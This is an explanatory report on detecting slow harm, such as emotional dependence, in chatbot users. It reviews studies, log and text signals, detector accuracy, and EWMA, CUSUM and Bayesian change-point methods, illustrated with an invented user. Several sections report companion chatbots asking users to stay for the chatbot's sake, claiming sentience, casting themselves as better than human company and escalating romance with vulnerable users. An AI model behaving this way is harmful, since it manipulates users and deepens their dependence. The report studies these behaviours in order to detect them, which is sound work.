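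A year later, 114 of the 149 participants answered another survey. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) found no significant differences between the original groups, so five weeks of assigned emotional use had no clear lasting effect. Participants' motives for using AI at the end of the first study better predicted problematic use a year later. Those with any wish to use it for company or escape scored about half a point higher on a scale from 1 to 5, a sizeable difference given the average score of 1.62.

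The follow-up survey also asked how often people used AI and whether they used it to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties. Problematic use correlated more strongly with these emotional purposes (0.69) than with frequency (0.44). Suh and colleagues then estimated how much of the link between earlier motivation and later problems each of the two could account for. For social motivation, emotional purpose accounted for 77% and frequency for 22%. They warn that such percentages are unstable with so few people, but purpose accounted for more than frequency did for all four kinds of motivation they tested, including wanting AI for practical help.

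The researchers interpret this as a drift towards emotional use, and advise watching for the drift instead of profiling people at sign-up. It's a sensible hypothesis, but they asked about purpose only in the final survey, so they never observed anyone drifting. Someone who had confided in AI from the first day would look the same in the data as someone who started doing so later. The problematic-use scale also partly measures whether people turn to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which is close to measuring whether they use it to manage their feelings. This overlap probably accounts for some of the 0.69.

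The study also provides little evidence about severe cases, because only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale. Suh and colleagues left out the item about failed attempts to cut down because it overlapped with another questionnaire in the survey. A monitor for dependence would need to include that item.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a drift into dependence might begin. Someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic answer. The next time something goes wrong, the chatbot seems a more obvious place to turn. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, writes that many users of general chatbots move to social and emotional use within a few days.

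Shi and colleagues draw their main evidence from the 981-person trial. At the start and end, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those with daily personal prompts, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those without prompts, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Because the trial assigned the personal prompts at random, reverse causation is unlikely to explain the difference between groups. But people may not act on a stated preference, and this measure was not one of the four main outcomes the researchers had named in advance.

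The group with practical prompts showed almost no change. This is some evidence against the idea that routine tasks are enough to redirect people, at least within a month. The risk seems to begin when the conversation becomes personal, and a monitor could try to identify when that happens. For Hanne, it happened in week 9, when she mentioned her partner to a chatbot she had used for statistics.

When users are asked why they use a chatbot, they may name their purpose too late or not at all. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them donated their chats. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it. But 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot, and 92.9% of the donors had at least one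 conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. Some of those conversations were role-play and may be no more than fiction, but the chats still contained far more companionship than the survey answers suggested.

Across all users, more intense chatbot use was associated with higher well-being. But people who named companionship as their main purpose had lower well-being (regression coefficient −0.48), and the gap was wider among those who used the chatbot intensively or told it more about themselves.

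Zhang and colleagues measured everyone only once. People with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their purpose, and people may seek a companion because they are already unhappy. The study also found more intense use among people who had been on the site longer. Use might deepen over time, or people who didn't like it might have left.

### How fast people change, and why averages hide it

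These studies suggest that emotional use can begin within days, and that attachment and preferences can change within a month. The timing of dependence is much less clear. Chandra and colleagues measured it weekly but stopped after five weeks, while Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only once, after a year. Neither study can show when someone like Hanne loses control. A monitor based on this evidence would need to follow people for months, without assuming that their dependence grows steadily.

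Average changes are mostly small, but a small average doesn't rule out serious harm to some users. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 users become a full point lonelier on a scale from 1 to 4, and the other 950 become 0.05 points less lonely. The average rises by only 0.0025 points. A trial would show no effect, although one user in 20 had become much lonelier. OpenAI likewise says of its own data that emotional use is so concentrated in a small group that its impact may not be noticeable in platform averages.

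Splitting people by amount of use helps, but the groups soon become too small. The heaviest tenth of the 981 participants is about 98 people, or roughly 11 for each of the nine conditions. The most common condition among them was the engaging voice with no set topic. That condition could plausibly lead to heavy use, but with so few people, this could easily be a coincidence.

Future trials could also count the people who got reliably worse. By the usual threshold for reliable change, about one person in 40 appears to worsen through measurement error alone, or about 25 of the trial's 981 participants. If 60 had crossed that threshold, that would be strong evidence that some really did get worse, even if the average hadn't changed. It would be reassuring if as many people worsened without a chatbot as with one.

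Even that count would leave out people who quit the study. Of those who did not return for the one-year follow-up, 74% had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned.

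## Signals in usage records and conversation text

A chatbot service's records cover everyone who keeps using it, including people who stop answering questionnaires. They contain the time of every message and usually the text. At least eight signals in those records could reveal slow harm. All of them can also change for reasons unrelated to harm, and researchers have hardly begun to test them against independent measures of harm.

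### Signals from timestamps

Time per day is the easiest signal to compute. Software groups messages into sessions, for instance by ending a session after 30 minutes of silence, and adds up the minutes. Hanne's four 20-minute sessions a week come to about 11 minutes a day, and twelve come to about 34. A rise like this may indicate dependence, or isolation if the user used to spend that time with friends. But the user may also be using the AI to finish a dissertation, or may have switched from a rival chatbot without using AI more overall. Counting work and personal conversations separately would make the signal more specific, but requires reading the text.

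Night-time use is the number of sessions that start between, say, midnight and 5 a.m. It may indicate deterioration, because people who are doing badly often sleep badly, but night nurses and parents of new babies produce the same pattern. The software needs the user's local time, or travel to another time zone can look like insomnia. The longest gap between messages each night is also useful, because someone who writes at 1 a.m. and again at 5 a.m. has slept for less than four hours in between. Phone sensors can measure sleep more directly. The problematic-use scale that Suh and colleagues adapted covers interference with sleep, but survey answers don't show how well night-time sessions would predict harm.

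The gap between sessions is the time from the last message of one session to the first message of the next. The typical gap adds little information beyond the number of sessions. Failed attempts to stop are more informative because they are close to the core of dependence. A user who deletes her account and restores it two days later, three times in a month, is probably trying to quit. A day without messages is harder to interpret, since she might be trying to quit or visiting her parents.

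Some companions message users first, as a participant in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described, and this can also shorten the gaps between sessions. If the company switches on such messages, many users will come back sooner without having become more dependent. The records should therefore show who started each session.

### Signals from the text

Measuring the share of emotional conversations requires a classifier to decide which ones are emotional. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) used one that scores each message from 0 to 1 on a list of emotions. They kept eight emotions and selected the conversations in which a user scored above 0.5 on at least one. 17,822 of 39,554 conversations (45%) met this threshold, which is a very high share, but these were screenshots that people had chosen to post on Reddit. The eight emotions included joy and optimism, so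 a conversation in which someone celebrated an exam result would also count.

A monitor should track pleasant and unpleasant emotions separately. A rise in unhappy conversations may mean that a user's wellbeing is deteriorating or, if they have shifted from practical to emotional use, that they are dependent, but a death in the family would cause the same rise.

Mentions of other people might reveal isolation. A language model can list the people a user mentions each week and note whether the user met or called them. Noting contact matters because a lonely person may write a great deal about an old friend. The signal fails for anyone who uses the chatbot only for work, and a user may stop mentioning friends just because those friendships have no problems. Direct statements of loneliness are easier to recognise. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through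 Human-LLM Chat Logs*, had a language model search the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. When they checked ten messages the model had marked as expressing isolation, they agreed with the label on nine. Their definition of isolation excluded being alone for practical reasons, such as working from home.

Statements that nothing will get better or that there is no point in trying express hopelessness and may indicate deterioration. A monitor should count the days on which they occur rather than the number of statements, because one terrible evening can produce twenty. Innocent causes include song lyrics, fiction, worry about somebody else and jokes about exams. Explicit suicidal statements need an answer straight away, without waiting for a weekly count. Software can wrongly mark messages as suicidal. Moore and colleagues read all 81 messages their model had marked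 this way and confirmed 69.

Deference to the AI is the habit of letting the chatbot decide. Sharma and colleagues found users who asked permission for basic decisions with phrases such as "can I" and "tell me what to do". Others asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent it almost unchanged and immediately asked for the next one. Some later regretted sending these messages and felt that the words had not been their own. A monitor can count requests for a decision or a script, and check whether they spread from difficult matters to trivial ones. This may indicate that the user is depending on the chatbot in place of their own judgement. But some people ask for wording because they are writing in a second language, and Sharma and colleagues stress that deference is not harmful in itself.

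Distress when the chatbot is unavailable is the textual signal closest to withdrawal, which most scales of problematic use include. It is also the hardest to observe, because a user can't write to a chatbot that is down. Detection has to rely on the first messages after an outage, a usage limit or a change of model, and on how often the user tried to reconnect. Because an outage affects many users at once, it also shows what an ordinary reaction looks like. Fear or grief about losing this particular chatbot is better evidence of dependence than anger at losing a tool, since a user with an urgent deadline can be furious without being dependent.

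### Fourteen behaviours in 114 transcripts

*From Reliance to Overreliance* is the most detailed attempt to find such signals in real companion conversations. The researchers compiled two lists from earlier literature, one of 14 ways users rely on a companion and one of 35 harms. They applied both to conversations that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated. After they removed pure role-play, 114 transcripts from 110 people remained. Three to five annotators read each transcript, and the researchers kept a label only if most annotators agreed on it.

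At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%). The researchers then tested whether three open language models could find the same behaviours. They could run these models without sending private conversations to another company. The last column gives the best F1 score, which combines precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity) into one number between 0 and 1. Both are counted over messages instead of people.

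| Behaviour of the user | Messages | Transcripts | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares private matters | 608 | 35 | 0.85 |
| Treats the AI as a real companion | 457 | 58 | 0.70 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 | 0.91 |
| Relies on it for emotional support | 178 | 16 | 0.78 |
| Lets it judge feelings or personal decisions | 87 | 13 | 0.93 |
| Is upset when it drops its expected role | 42 | 8 | 0.77 |
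| Picks up an emotion from it | 32 | 9 | 0.91 |
| Fears or grieves its loss | 27 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Makes it part of their own identity | 26 | 3 | 0.91 |
| Is hurt after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 | 0.78 |
| Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Feels less alone because of it | 7 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Has less need to talk to other people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Keeps coming back despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

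The 63.2% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the two most common behaviours are telling the AI about one's life and treating it as a companion, and most people who use companion AI would do one or the other. The researchers don't regard any single behaviour as proof of harm. Reliance was also very unevenly spread, with five transcripts containing about 61% of the messages that showed it.

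Harms appeared in 12 transcripts, or 10.5%. The list of 35 harms covers harm to the individual, to particular relationships and to wider social life. The most common were negative emotions, with 37 instances, and dependency, with 19. Thirteen never appeared, including isolation and depression. Some of the 110 people may still have been isolated, because annotators recorded a harm only if the user had written about it and the text linked it to the chatbot. Loneliness after a breakup, for example, would not count unless the chatbot had made it worse.

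The study found that reliance and harm often occurred together, but this is weak evidence that one predicts the other, because the same annotators found both in the same text and the definitions overlap. The harm "dependency" includes relying on the AI for emotional support, which is nearly the same as one of the 14 behaviours.

Twelve of the 14 detectors passed the researchers' test, which required an F1 of at least 0.70 and good performance on messages without the behaviour. For each behaviour, the researchers reported the best of 24 combinations of model and prompt. They used the same messages to choose the best combination and to score it, so the scores are probably a little too high. The perfect score for feeling less alone is based on seven messages from four transcripts, and several other combinations found none of them.

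No combination detected either of the last two behaviours in the table. Both are among the most important for slow harm, because one is a failed attempt to cut down and the other is replacing human contact. But one example of the first and five of the second are too few to show that language models can't recognise them. The human annotators also had trouble, agreeing less often on these two than on any of the other twelve.

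Such patterns had little chance of appearing in the data, because only 63 people's files had usable timestamps and half of those files covered less than about three hours. The researchers suggest that usage records and users' own reports may be better evidence of compulsive use and loss of human contact.

### Why precision falls in real use

The detectors' test contained four messages without a given behaviour for every one with it. This fixed ratio allowed a fair comparison between common and rare behaviours but, as the researchers warn, it makes precision look far better than it would be in practice.

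The best detector for emotional support had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.78. Given 100 messages with the behaviour and 400 without, it would correctly mark about 78 and wrongly mark about 20. The full set of transcripts, however, had about 7,050 messages without the behaviour for every 100 with it. At the same error rate, the detector would wrongly mark about 360 of those 7,050, and only 18% of its marks would be right.

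The true precision is probably higher, because half of the test's negative examples showed some other form of reliance and were unusually easy to confuse with the behaviour being detected. If all the false positives came from those examples, precision would be about 56%. On a general assistant, where most people ask about things like spreadsheets and recipes, the behaviour would be rarer, which would lower precision. Moore and colleagues had a similar problem with real conversations. In random samples of messages, human annotators agreed with only 19 of the 49 labels that the language model assigned.

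A weekly count is still useful with some of these errors. If a detector wrongly marks about two in every hundred of Hanne's messages, a jump to fifteen in a hundred would be visible. The count can mislead when the error rate changes with her use. A detector that is accurate on statistics questions but poor on messages about breakups would wrongly mark more of her messages from week 9 onwards, which would look like growing dependence.

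### Role-play

A user who plays a vampire's widow may write that she can't go on without her beloved. Her words aren't evidence of her own state of mind, so *From Reliance to Overreliance* excluded the 41 of its 155 transcripts that consisted only of role-play. The researchers identified these by hand, which a company with millions of users can't do. Some fiction still remained. One of the 12 transcripts with harms centred on an invented breakup, and one user counted as treating the AI as a real companion had asked about its "life as a spy".

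Fiction also makes the chatbot's messages harder to classify with software. Akpinar and colleagues used a language model to check whether Replika's replies claimed that it had a physical body, and the model flagged 26.7% of them. About three quarters of the flagged replies contained actions between asterisks, the usual notation for stage directions, compared with a quarter of the unflagged replies. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the flagged replies were sincere claims.

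Monitoring should cover role-play to some extent. One person Moore and colleagues studied started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. People can also lose sleep and friends because of a story they know is invented. A sensible compromise is to label each session as role-play, sincere or unclear, then exclude role-play from the text signals but keep it in the timestamp signals. Sessions in which a regular role-player steps out of character to talk about their own life should be counted separately.

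### Watching the chatbot instead of the user

Akpinar and colleagues avoid judging the user by applying their eight detectors only to the chatbot's replies. Four detect claims to be conscious or to have a human life history, a body or emotions. The other four detect replies in which the chatbot asks the user to stay for its sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree with the user whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone else's privacy.

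Because no suitable collection of labelled examples existed, the researchers made one. They generated prompts likely to provoke each behaviour, collected 47,062 replies from several chatbots and had language models label them. One person checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4%. The best detector works in two stages:

1. A small, cheap classifier scores each reply for each of the eight behaviours. Its threshold is low, so that it passes on at least 90% of the real cases along with many false ones.
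2. A language model judges only the replies that the classifier has passed on. It gives three separate verdicts, and the majority decides.

On human-labelled replies set aside for testing, the two stages together averaged a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76 across the eight behaviours. The language model alone averaged 0.80 and 0.78 and needed almost four times as many calls. On a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where the behaviours are rare, the first stage cut the number of calls by about 97%.

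The detector's precision of 0.86 probably overstates how precise it would be in ordinary use, because the test sample contained far more of these behaviours. On real Replika conversations, precision was about 0.76, with wide uncertainty. Nobody has measured what share of the behaviours the detector misses in real conversations.

There is a good case for monitoring a companion chatbot's replies, because the company can change them, whereas it can't give a user more friends. If the chatbot begs people not to leave, the company should fix that without waiting to find out who has been harmed. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described similar behaviour, such as companions that claimed to need them. One user's companion told her that her parents might not understand how much a concert meant to her. Monitoring replies also means that staff don't have to label users' confessions, although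 a reply such as "I'm sorry that your partner left" still reveals a good deal about the user.

A monitor that checks only the chatbot's replies can't detect what happens to the user. Hanne's chatbot replies sensibly, so the detectors would have nothing to flag while she stops seeing her friends. In one of the donated transcripts, a chatbot reasonably encouraged a user to see a therapist. The important information was in her answer that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

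Akpinar and colleagues haven't shown that any pattern of replies predicts harm, and they advise against using their detectors to judge individual users. Their approach is probably the better place to start for a company that wants to find bad behaviour in its product, but finding out whether a particular person is getting worse also requires signals from that person.

### How behaviours cluster in the logs of harmed users

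Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots. All of them showed signs of delusional thinking in their logs, and some had come to believe that they had supernatural powers or had made great discoveries in physics. A language model applied 28 labels to the users' and chatbots' messages.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same point. It is not possible to tell from the logs whether the affection kept people talking or whether people who were already absorbed were more affectionate.

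Akpinar and colleagues ran their detectors on 705 conversations from the same group of people. Once a behaviour had appeared in a reply, it was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as average to appear in the next one. The highest figure was for replies that asked the user to stay or return for the chatbot's sake. Part of this persistence probably comes from differences between conversations, since romance tends to continue throughout some conversations and never appear in others.

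Flagged replies from the same evening are not independent evidence, so a monitor should count the days or sessions in which a behaviour occurs at least once.

These analyses cover the next few messages or the rest of a conversation, and neither follows a behaviour from week to week. Eleven of the logs would allow this, because they have dates and span between 346 and 1,006 days. In ten of the eleven, the longest conversation came in the first half of the person's history, so a monitor that relied on conversations getting steadily longer could have missed most of these people.

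The logs can't be used to set thresholds because the study had no comparison group of people who came to no harm. Some labels would also be useless as alarms because they are nearly always present and have little room to rise. In the average log, 65% of the chatbot's messages praised or encouraged the user. Moore and colleagues say their labels describe these cases and can't identify delusional conversations in general.

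### A weekly table for one user

Software can reduce Hanne's records to one column of numbers each week. A week is a convenient unit because it includes both working days and weekends. The values here are invented to fit her history.

| Signal | Weeks 1–8 (average) | Week 12 | Week 18 | Week 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 4 | 9 | 12 | 10 |
| Minutes per day | 11 | 26 | 34 | 29 |
| Sessions started after midnight | 0 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
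| Longest gap between sessions, in hours | 60 | 36 | 22 | 33 |
| Emotional conversations | 0 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| People she mentions meeting or calling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Days with low mood or hopelessness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Requests for a decision or a script | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Distress when the chatbot is unavailable | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Chatbot replies with a risk factor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

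Her distress during outages is unknown because there were none in these weeks. Recording it as zero would wrongly suggest that she had stayed calm during an outage. The table should also list the version of each detector that produced the numbers, since a new version can suddenly change a count.

A rise in several signals is more convincing than a rise in one, but the signals aren't independent. Someone who starts talking to a chatbot after midnight because she can't sleep will have more sessions, more minutes of use and more emotional conversations, all from the same cause.

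The row that counts mentions of other people is misleading. Hanne spent every Thursday with two friends during the first eight weeks, but the count was zero because she only asked the chatbot about statistics. In week 12 she mentioned calling her sister, so the count rose even though her actual contact with people was falling. Her first eight weeks can't serve as a baseline for this signal, and a monitor would do better to start counting once she has begun to talk about her life.

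She tried to stop in week 20 and failed, but in the table that week looks like a slight improvement, with fewer sessions and a longest gap of 33 hours. That gap is much shorter than the 60 hours that were normal for her in the spring, when she wasn't trying to stop. The service would have to ask her to find out about the failed attempt.

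## Telling a lasting change from ordinary variation in one person's record

Hanne's sessions rose from four a week to nine and then twelve, before falling to ten in week 20. The rise is obvious in six months of records, but a monitor has to detect it as it happens, when a single week with nine sessions could be the start of a habit or just the result of rainy November weather.

Factories have a similar problem. A machine that fills water bottles never puts exactly the same amount in each one, and engineers want to know when the variation has become a fault. They call their methods for this statistical process control. Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022), in *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, explain how to apply one of them to a person's mood ratings. The first step is to record a period when all is well and calculate its mean and standard deviation.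 Software then standardises each new value against that baseline:

*z* = (today's value − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation

A *z* of 1 means one standard deviation above this person's usual level. The detectors described here differ in how they combine evidence from many days.

### The exponentially weighted moving average

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a running average in which recent days count most. It starts at 0, and each day the software updates it:

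*E* today = *w* × *z* today + (1 − *w*) × *E* yesterday

The weight *w* is usually small. The monitor raises a flag when *E* exceeds a fixed limit:

limit = *L* × √(*w* / (2 − *w*))

*Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context* (Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans, 2026) uses a weight of 0.1 and an *L* of 2.40, which gives a limit of 2.40 × √(0.1 / 1.9), or 0.55.

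Suppose a user's daily value rises by one standard deviation and stays there. Without random variation, *E* is 0.10 on the first day, 0.19 on the second and 0.52 on the seventh. On day 8 it reaches 0.57 and crosses the limit. If the value instead drifts upwards by 0.01 standard deviations a day, *E* lags about nine days behind it and crosses the limit on day 65, when the user's value is already 0.65 standard deviations above baseline. In real data, random variation would make both alarms earlier or later.

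Random variation also causes false alarms. The average run length is the average number of observations before a detector raises its first alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. With these settings and no change, it is about 370 observations, or roughly one false alarm per user a year on daily data. If the risk is about the same every day, 22% of users whose behaviour hasn't changed will have a false alarm within 90 days, so a large service will have many false alarms.

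A smaller weight averages over more days, which makes small changes easier to detect but slows the detection of large ones. Smit and colleagues report that industry usually uses weights between 0.05 and 0.25, and that 0.05 to 0.10 seems to work well for daily averages of mood. They advise choosing the average run length first, based on how serious a false alarm would be, and then calculating *L* from it. A longer run length may delay detection only slightly. In one of their simulations, raising it from 100 to 1,000 observations delayed detection of a one-standard-deviation rise by three observations.

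Crossing the limit doesn't prove that a change will last. If a student's use is two standard deviations above normal for the seven days before an exam and then returns to normal, *E* crosses the limit on day 4 and stays above it until day 13. A monitor could wait until *E* has been above the limit for 21 days in a row. This would exclude the exam, but the monitor would flag a sudden lasting rise on day 28 instead of day 8. That delay is reasonable for harm that develops over months. Schreuder and colleagues regard it as an open question how long a warning should persist before anyone trusts it.

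Hanne's count rises from four sessions a week to nine at the start of week 10. If her daily sessions vary as much as random arrivals would, the rise is about 0.94 standard deviations, and *E* crosses the limit on the second day of week 11. The crossing comes about five weeks before the harm event that her loneliness scores later confirm. But the chart detects only a change in use, so the monitor still needs her monthly questionnaires.

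### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up deviations from the baseline instead of averaging them:

*C* today = the larger of 0 and (*C* yesterday + *z* today − *k*)

The monitor raises a flag when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*. A larger *h* means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Subtracting *k* every day pulls the sum back towards zero, so only a run of values mostly above *k* can build it up. Without this subtraction, the sum would wander further from zero even if nothing changed. As Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, *k* should be half the size of the shift one wants to detect, so a *k* of 0.5 is best for a rise of one standard deviation. No other detector with the same average time before a false alarm detects a rise of that size faster on average.

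Common settings are *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. With a drift of 0.01 a day, *C* stays at zero for the first 50 days because the total drift has not yet exceeded *k*, and it crosses the threshold on about day 82. The EWMA signals 17 days earlier, but the comparison slightly favors it because this CUSUM also has fewer false alarms. Bourazas's table of thresholds allows a fairer comparison. The times below ignore noise, and all the detectors detect only increases.

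| Detector | Average observations before a false alarm | Sudden rise of 1 standard deviation | Drift of 0.01 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWMA, *w* = 0.1, *L* = 2.40 | 370 | Day 8 | Day 65 |
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5 | 930 | Day 11 | Day 82 |
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.5, *h* = 4.095 | 370 | Day 9 | Day 79 |
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.25, *h* = 6.708 | 370 | Day 9 | Day 62 |
| CUSUM, *k* = 0.1, *h* = 10.722 | 370 | Day 12 | Day 56 |

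The choice of *k* matters more here than the choice between EWMA and CUSUM. For slow harm, *k* = 0.25 looks better than the usual 0.5, because it detects the drift 17 days sooner and detects the sudden rise on the same day as 0.5 does.

Both methods detect small changes much faster than a rule that raises an alarm when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that the single-value rule takes 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while the CUSUM and an EWMA with a weight of 0.2 each take about 10. The single-value rule is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations, so a monitor can run it alongside one of the others.

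A CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change, which is the first observation after *C* was last at zero. This date can be well off. In one example in the chapter, the mean rises at observation 8 and the CUSUM raises an alarm at observation 12, but *C* was last at zero at observation 1, so the estimated date is observation 2. Anyone matching a flag to a breakup or a product update should allow for errors of this size.

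A CUSUM set up to detect increases won't detect a fall in the number of friends a user mentions, so that signal needs one set up to detect decreases. More erratic behaviour can also set off an alarm when the average hasn't changed. Bourazas calculates that doubling the standard deviation shortens the average run length from 200 observations to about 15.

Standardising works badly for rare events. Hanne had no sessions after midnight in her first eight weeks, so her baseline standard deviation is zero and *z* can't be calculated. Smit and colleagues suggest setting the limit at zero for such measures, which makes sense for self-harm but would flag Hanne for one sleepless night. A CUSUM for counts is a better choice. It adds up the raw weekly count minus a different *k*:

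*k* = (raised rate − normal rate) / (ln raised rate − ln normal rate)

With an assumed normal rate of 0.2 late sessions a week and a raised rate of 2, *k* is about 0.78. A week with one late session adds 0.22 to the sum, and Hanne's week 18, with six, adds 5.22. The builder would then use simulation to find a suitable threshold.

*PersonaDrift* (2025) tested both detectors on text from eight simulated users whose emotional tone gradually flattened, as it may in dementia. The CUSUM had an F1 score above 0.96 for nearly all of them, even when the decline was slow, while natural variation in tone affected the EWMA more. These scores are encouraging, but simulated users are probably more regular than real ones, and the simulation did not include changes in circumstances such as a new job or a noisy neighbour.

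### Bayesian online change-point detection

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, take a different approach. Instead of measuring how far someone has moved from a fixed baseline, they estimate how long the current pattern has lasted. They call this time the run length (which is unrelated to the average run length of an alarm). The software keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all when a new value arrives:

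1. For each run length, calculate how probable the new value is, given only the data since that run began.
2. Multiply this by the run length's current probability.
3. Give most of the result to the possibility that the run continues and is now one observation longer.
4. Give the rest to the possibility that a new run has started. This share is called the hazard.
5. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and update the estimated mean and spread for each run.

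With weekly data, setting the hazard to a constant 1/50 means assuming that a change occurs every 50 weeks on average. A larger hazard makes the software more likely to report a change.

Suppose the software gives a 95% probability to a pattern that began months ago and 5% to one that began last week. This week's count has a probability of 0.02 under the old pattern and 0.09 under the new one. If the hazard, the chance that a new pattern starts in any given week, is 0.02, the probability of the old pattern falls to 79%, that of the new one rises to 19%, and the remaining 2% goes to a change this week. If next week's count has the same probabilities under the two patterns, the probability of the new pattern rises to 50% and that of the old one falls to 47%.

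With a constant hazard, the probability of a change at the latest observation equals the hazard whatever the data, so an alarm based on that probability would never go off. The alarm should instead use the probability that the current pattern is less than, say, four weeks old, which rises quickly in the example.

The method can detect changes in more than the mean. Adams and MacKay applied it to daily returns on the Dow Jones index, where the size of the swings changed, and to weekly counts of coal-mining disasters. A version for mood could therefore detect that someone's mood had become less stable without becoming sadder on average. The method needs only modest computation because the software can discard run lengths with negligible probability.

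This method suits sudden changes best, because it assumes that the data are independent and follow one fixed pattern between changes. A slow drift has no single moment of change, so the software may divide it into several short runs or pick a date that means little. It also adapts to the current pattern. After ten weeks at twelve sessions a week, it would correctly report that Hanne's pattern had been stable for ten weeks, but a stable pattern can still be unhealthy. A monitor would have to compare her current run with an earlier one. The method is probably most useful for dating a sudden change and for checking whether a baseline period already contains one.

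### When there is no healthy "before"

A companion AI service has no record of a user from before the first session, and some people start using a chatbot because they are already lonely or unwell. Their first month may then be a poor baseline, whereas a factory can repair a machine before recording its baseline. If such a user stays equally unwell, a comparison with that month will show no change. If they recover slightly and then relapse, the relapse may look normal because it resembles the first month.

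Healthy people also use a companion differently at first than they do later. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) notes that users' expectations, disclosures and reasons for coming back change over time. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that non-linear patterns of use take at least four weeks to emerge. A baseline taken in the first two weeks may therefore mostly reflect curiosity about the companion.

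The harm may even begin with the first session. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in detecting a decline in a language model's reasoning during long conversations. The decline began at the first turn, before any reference period, and the best detector found only 6.7% of the later target changes. A chatbot that gradually draws in a new user could likewise leave a record with no period from before the harm began.

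A baseline can also become misleading later if it is extended to include a period of distress. Smit and colleagues describe a participant who rated their mood up to four times a day for 114 days. Their grandmother died on day 45, and a COVID-19 lockdown began on day 74. With the first 44 days as the baseline, the EWMA showed that the participant felt more "down" soon after the death and stayed that way. With the first 74 days as the baseline, the weeks of grief raised both the average and the limit, so the participant seemed to return to normal before the lockdown, although their mood was still worse than before the death. A therapist using the second chart might have stopped helping too soon.

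Comparing each day with the previous 28 days keeps the baseline up to date, but it hides slow change because the baseline moves too. With a drift of 0.01 standard deviations a day, the average of the previous 28 days is 14.5 days behind, so the gap settles at 0.145. The EWMA settles at the same value and, without noise, never crosses its limit of 0.55. The drift would have to be almost four times as fast to cross it. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. So does a comparison with a 28-day period that ended 60 days earlier, for which the gap would reach 0.745.

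A fixed baseline goes out of date as people change jobs, move house and find new uses for a chatbot. The service could replace it after a questionnaire shows that the user is doing well. If the service replaced it automatically, any lasting harm would become part of the new baseline and no longer show up as a change.

The length of the baseline matters because a short one gives a poor estimate of the mean. About one person in six will have a baseline mean that is at least one standard error too low, which makes ordinary days look high. Bourazas gives an approximation for average run length that shows the effect on a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and a nominal 370 observations between false alarms:

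| Days in the baseline | Standard error of the mean, in standard deviations | Average run length if the mean is one standard error too low |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.38 | 45 |
| 28 | 0.19 | 115 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 150 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 195 |

These figures assume independent days and a known standard deviation, so real baselines will be worse. Errors in the other direction slow detection instead. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends a wider limit to allow for the uncertainty. In its example, even with 100 baseline observations, *L* has to rise from 2.94 to 3.38 to give 90% confidence that false alarms will be as rare as intended, which slows detection only slightly.

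### Personal, population and blended baselines

From the first day, a population baseline can show that a new user who talks to a chatbot for six hours a night is unusual, which the user's own record can't. But it doesn't distinguish people who have changed from people who were always different. *AI-enabled passive digital phenotyping of experiential negative symptoms in schizophrenia-spectrum disorders* warns that the two are not interchangeable, since someone who always moves around little isn't necessarily someone whose condition is getting worse. The review adds that models fitted to individuals often do better than population models, although most of the evidence comes from testing within the original datasets.

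Anti-doping authorities used to compare an athlete's haematocrit, the share of the blood made up of red cells, with a fixed limit of 50% for men. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) cites research in which 10.4% of elite male rowers had natural values above 51%. The athlete biological passport has since replaced the fixed limits. *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* explains that an athlete's first sample is compared with population limits, and each later one with limits based partly on the athlete's own results. Those limits are meant to flag no more than one normal sample in 100.

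A simple blended baseline is a weighted average of the personal and population means. With *n* weeks of personal data, the personal mean gets this weight:

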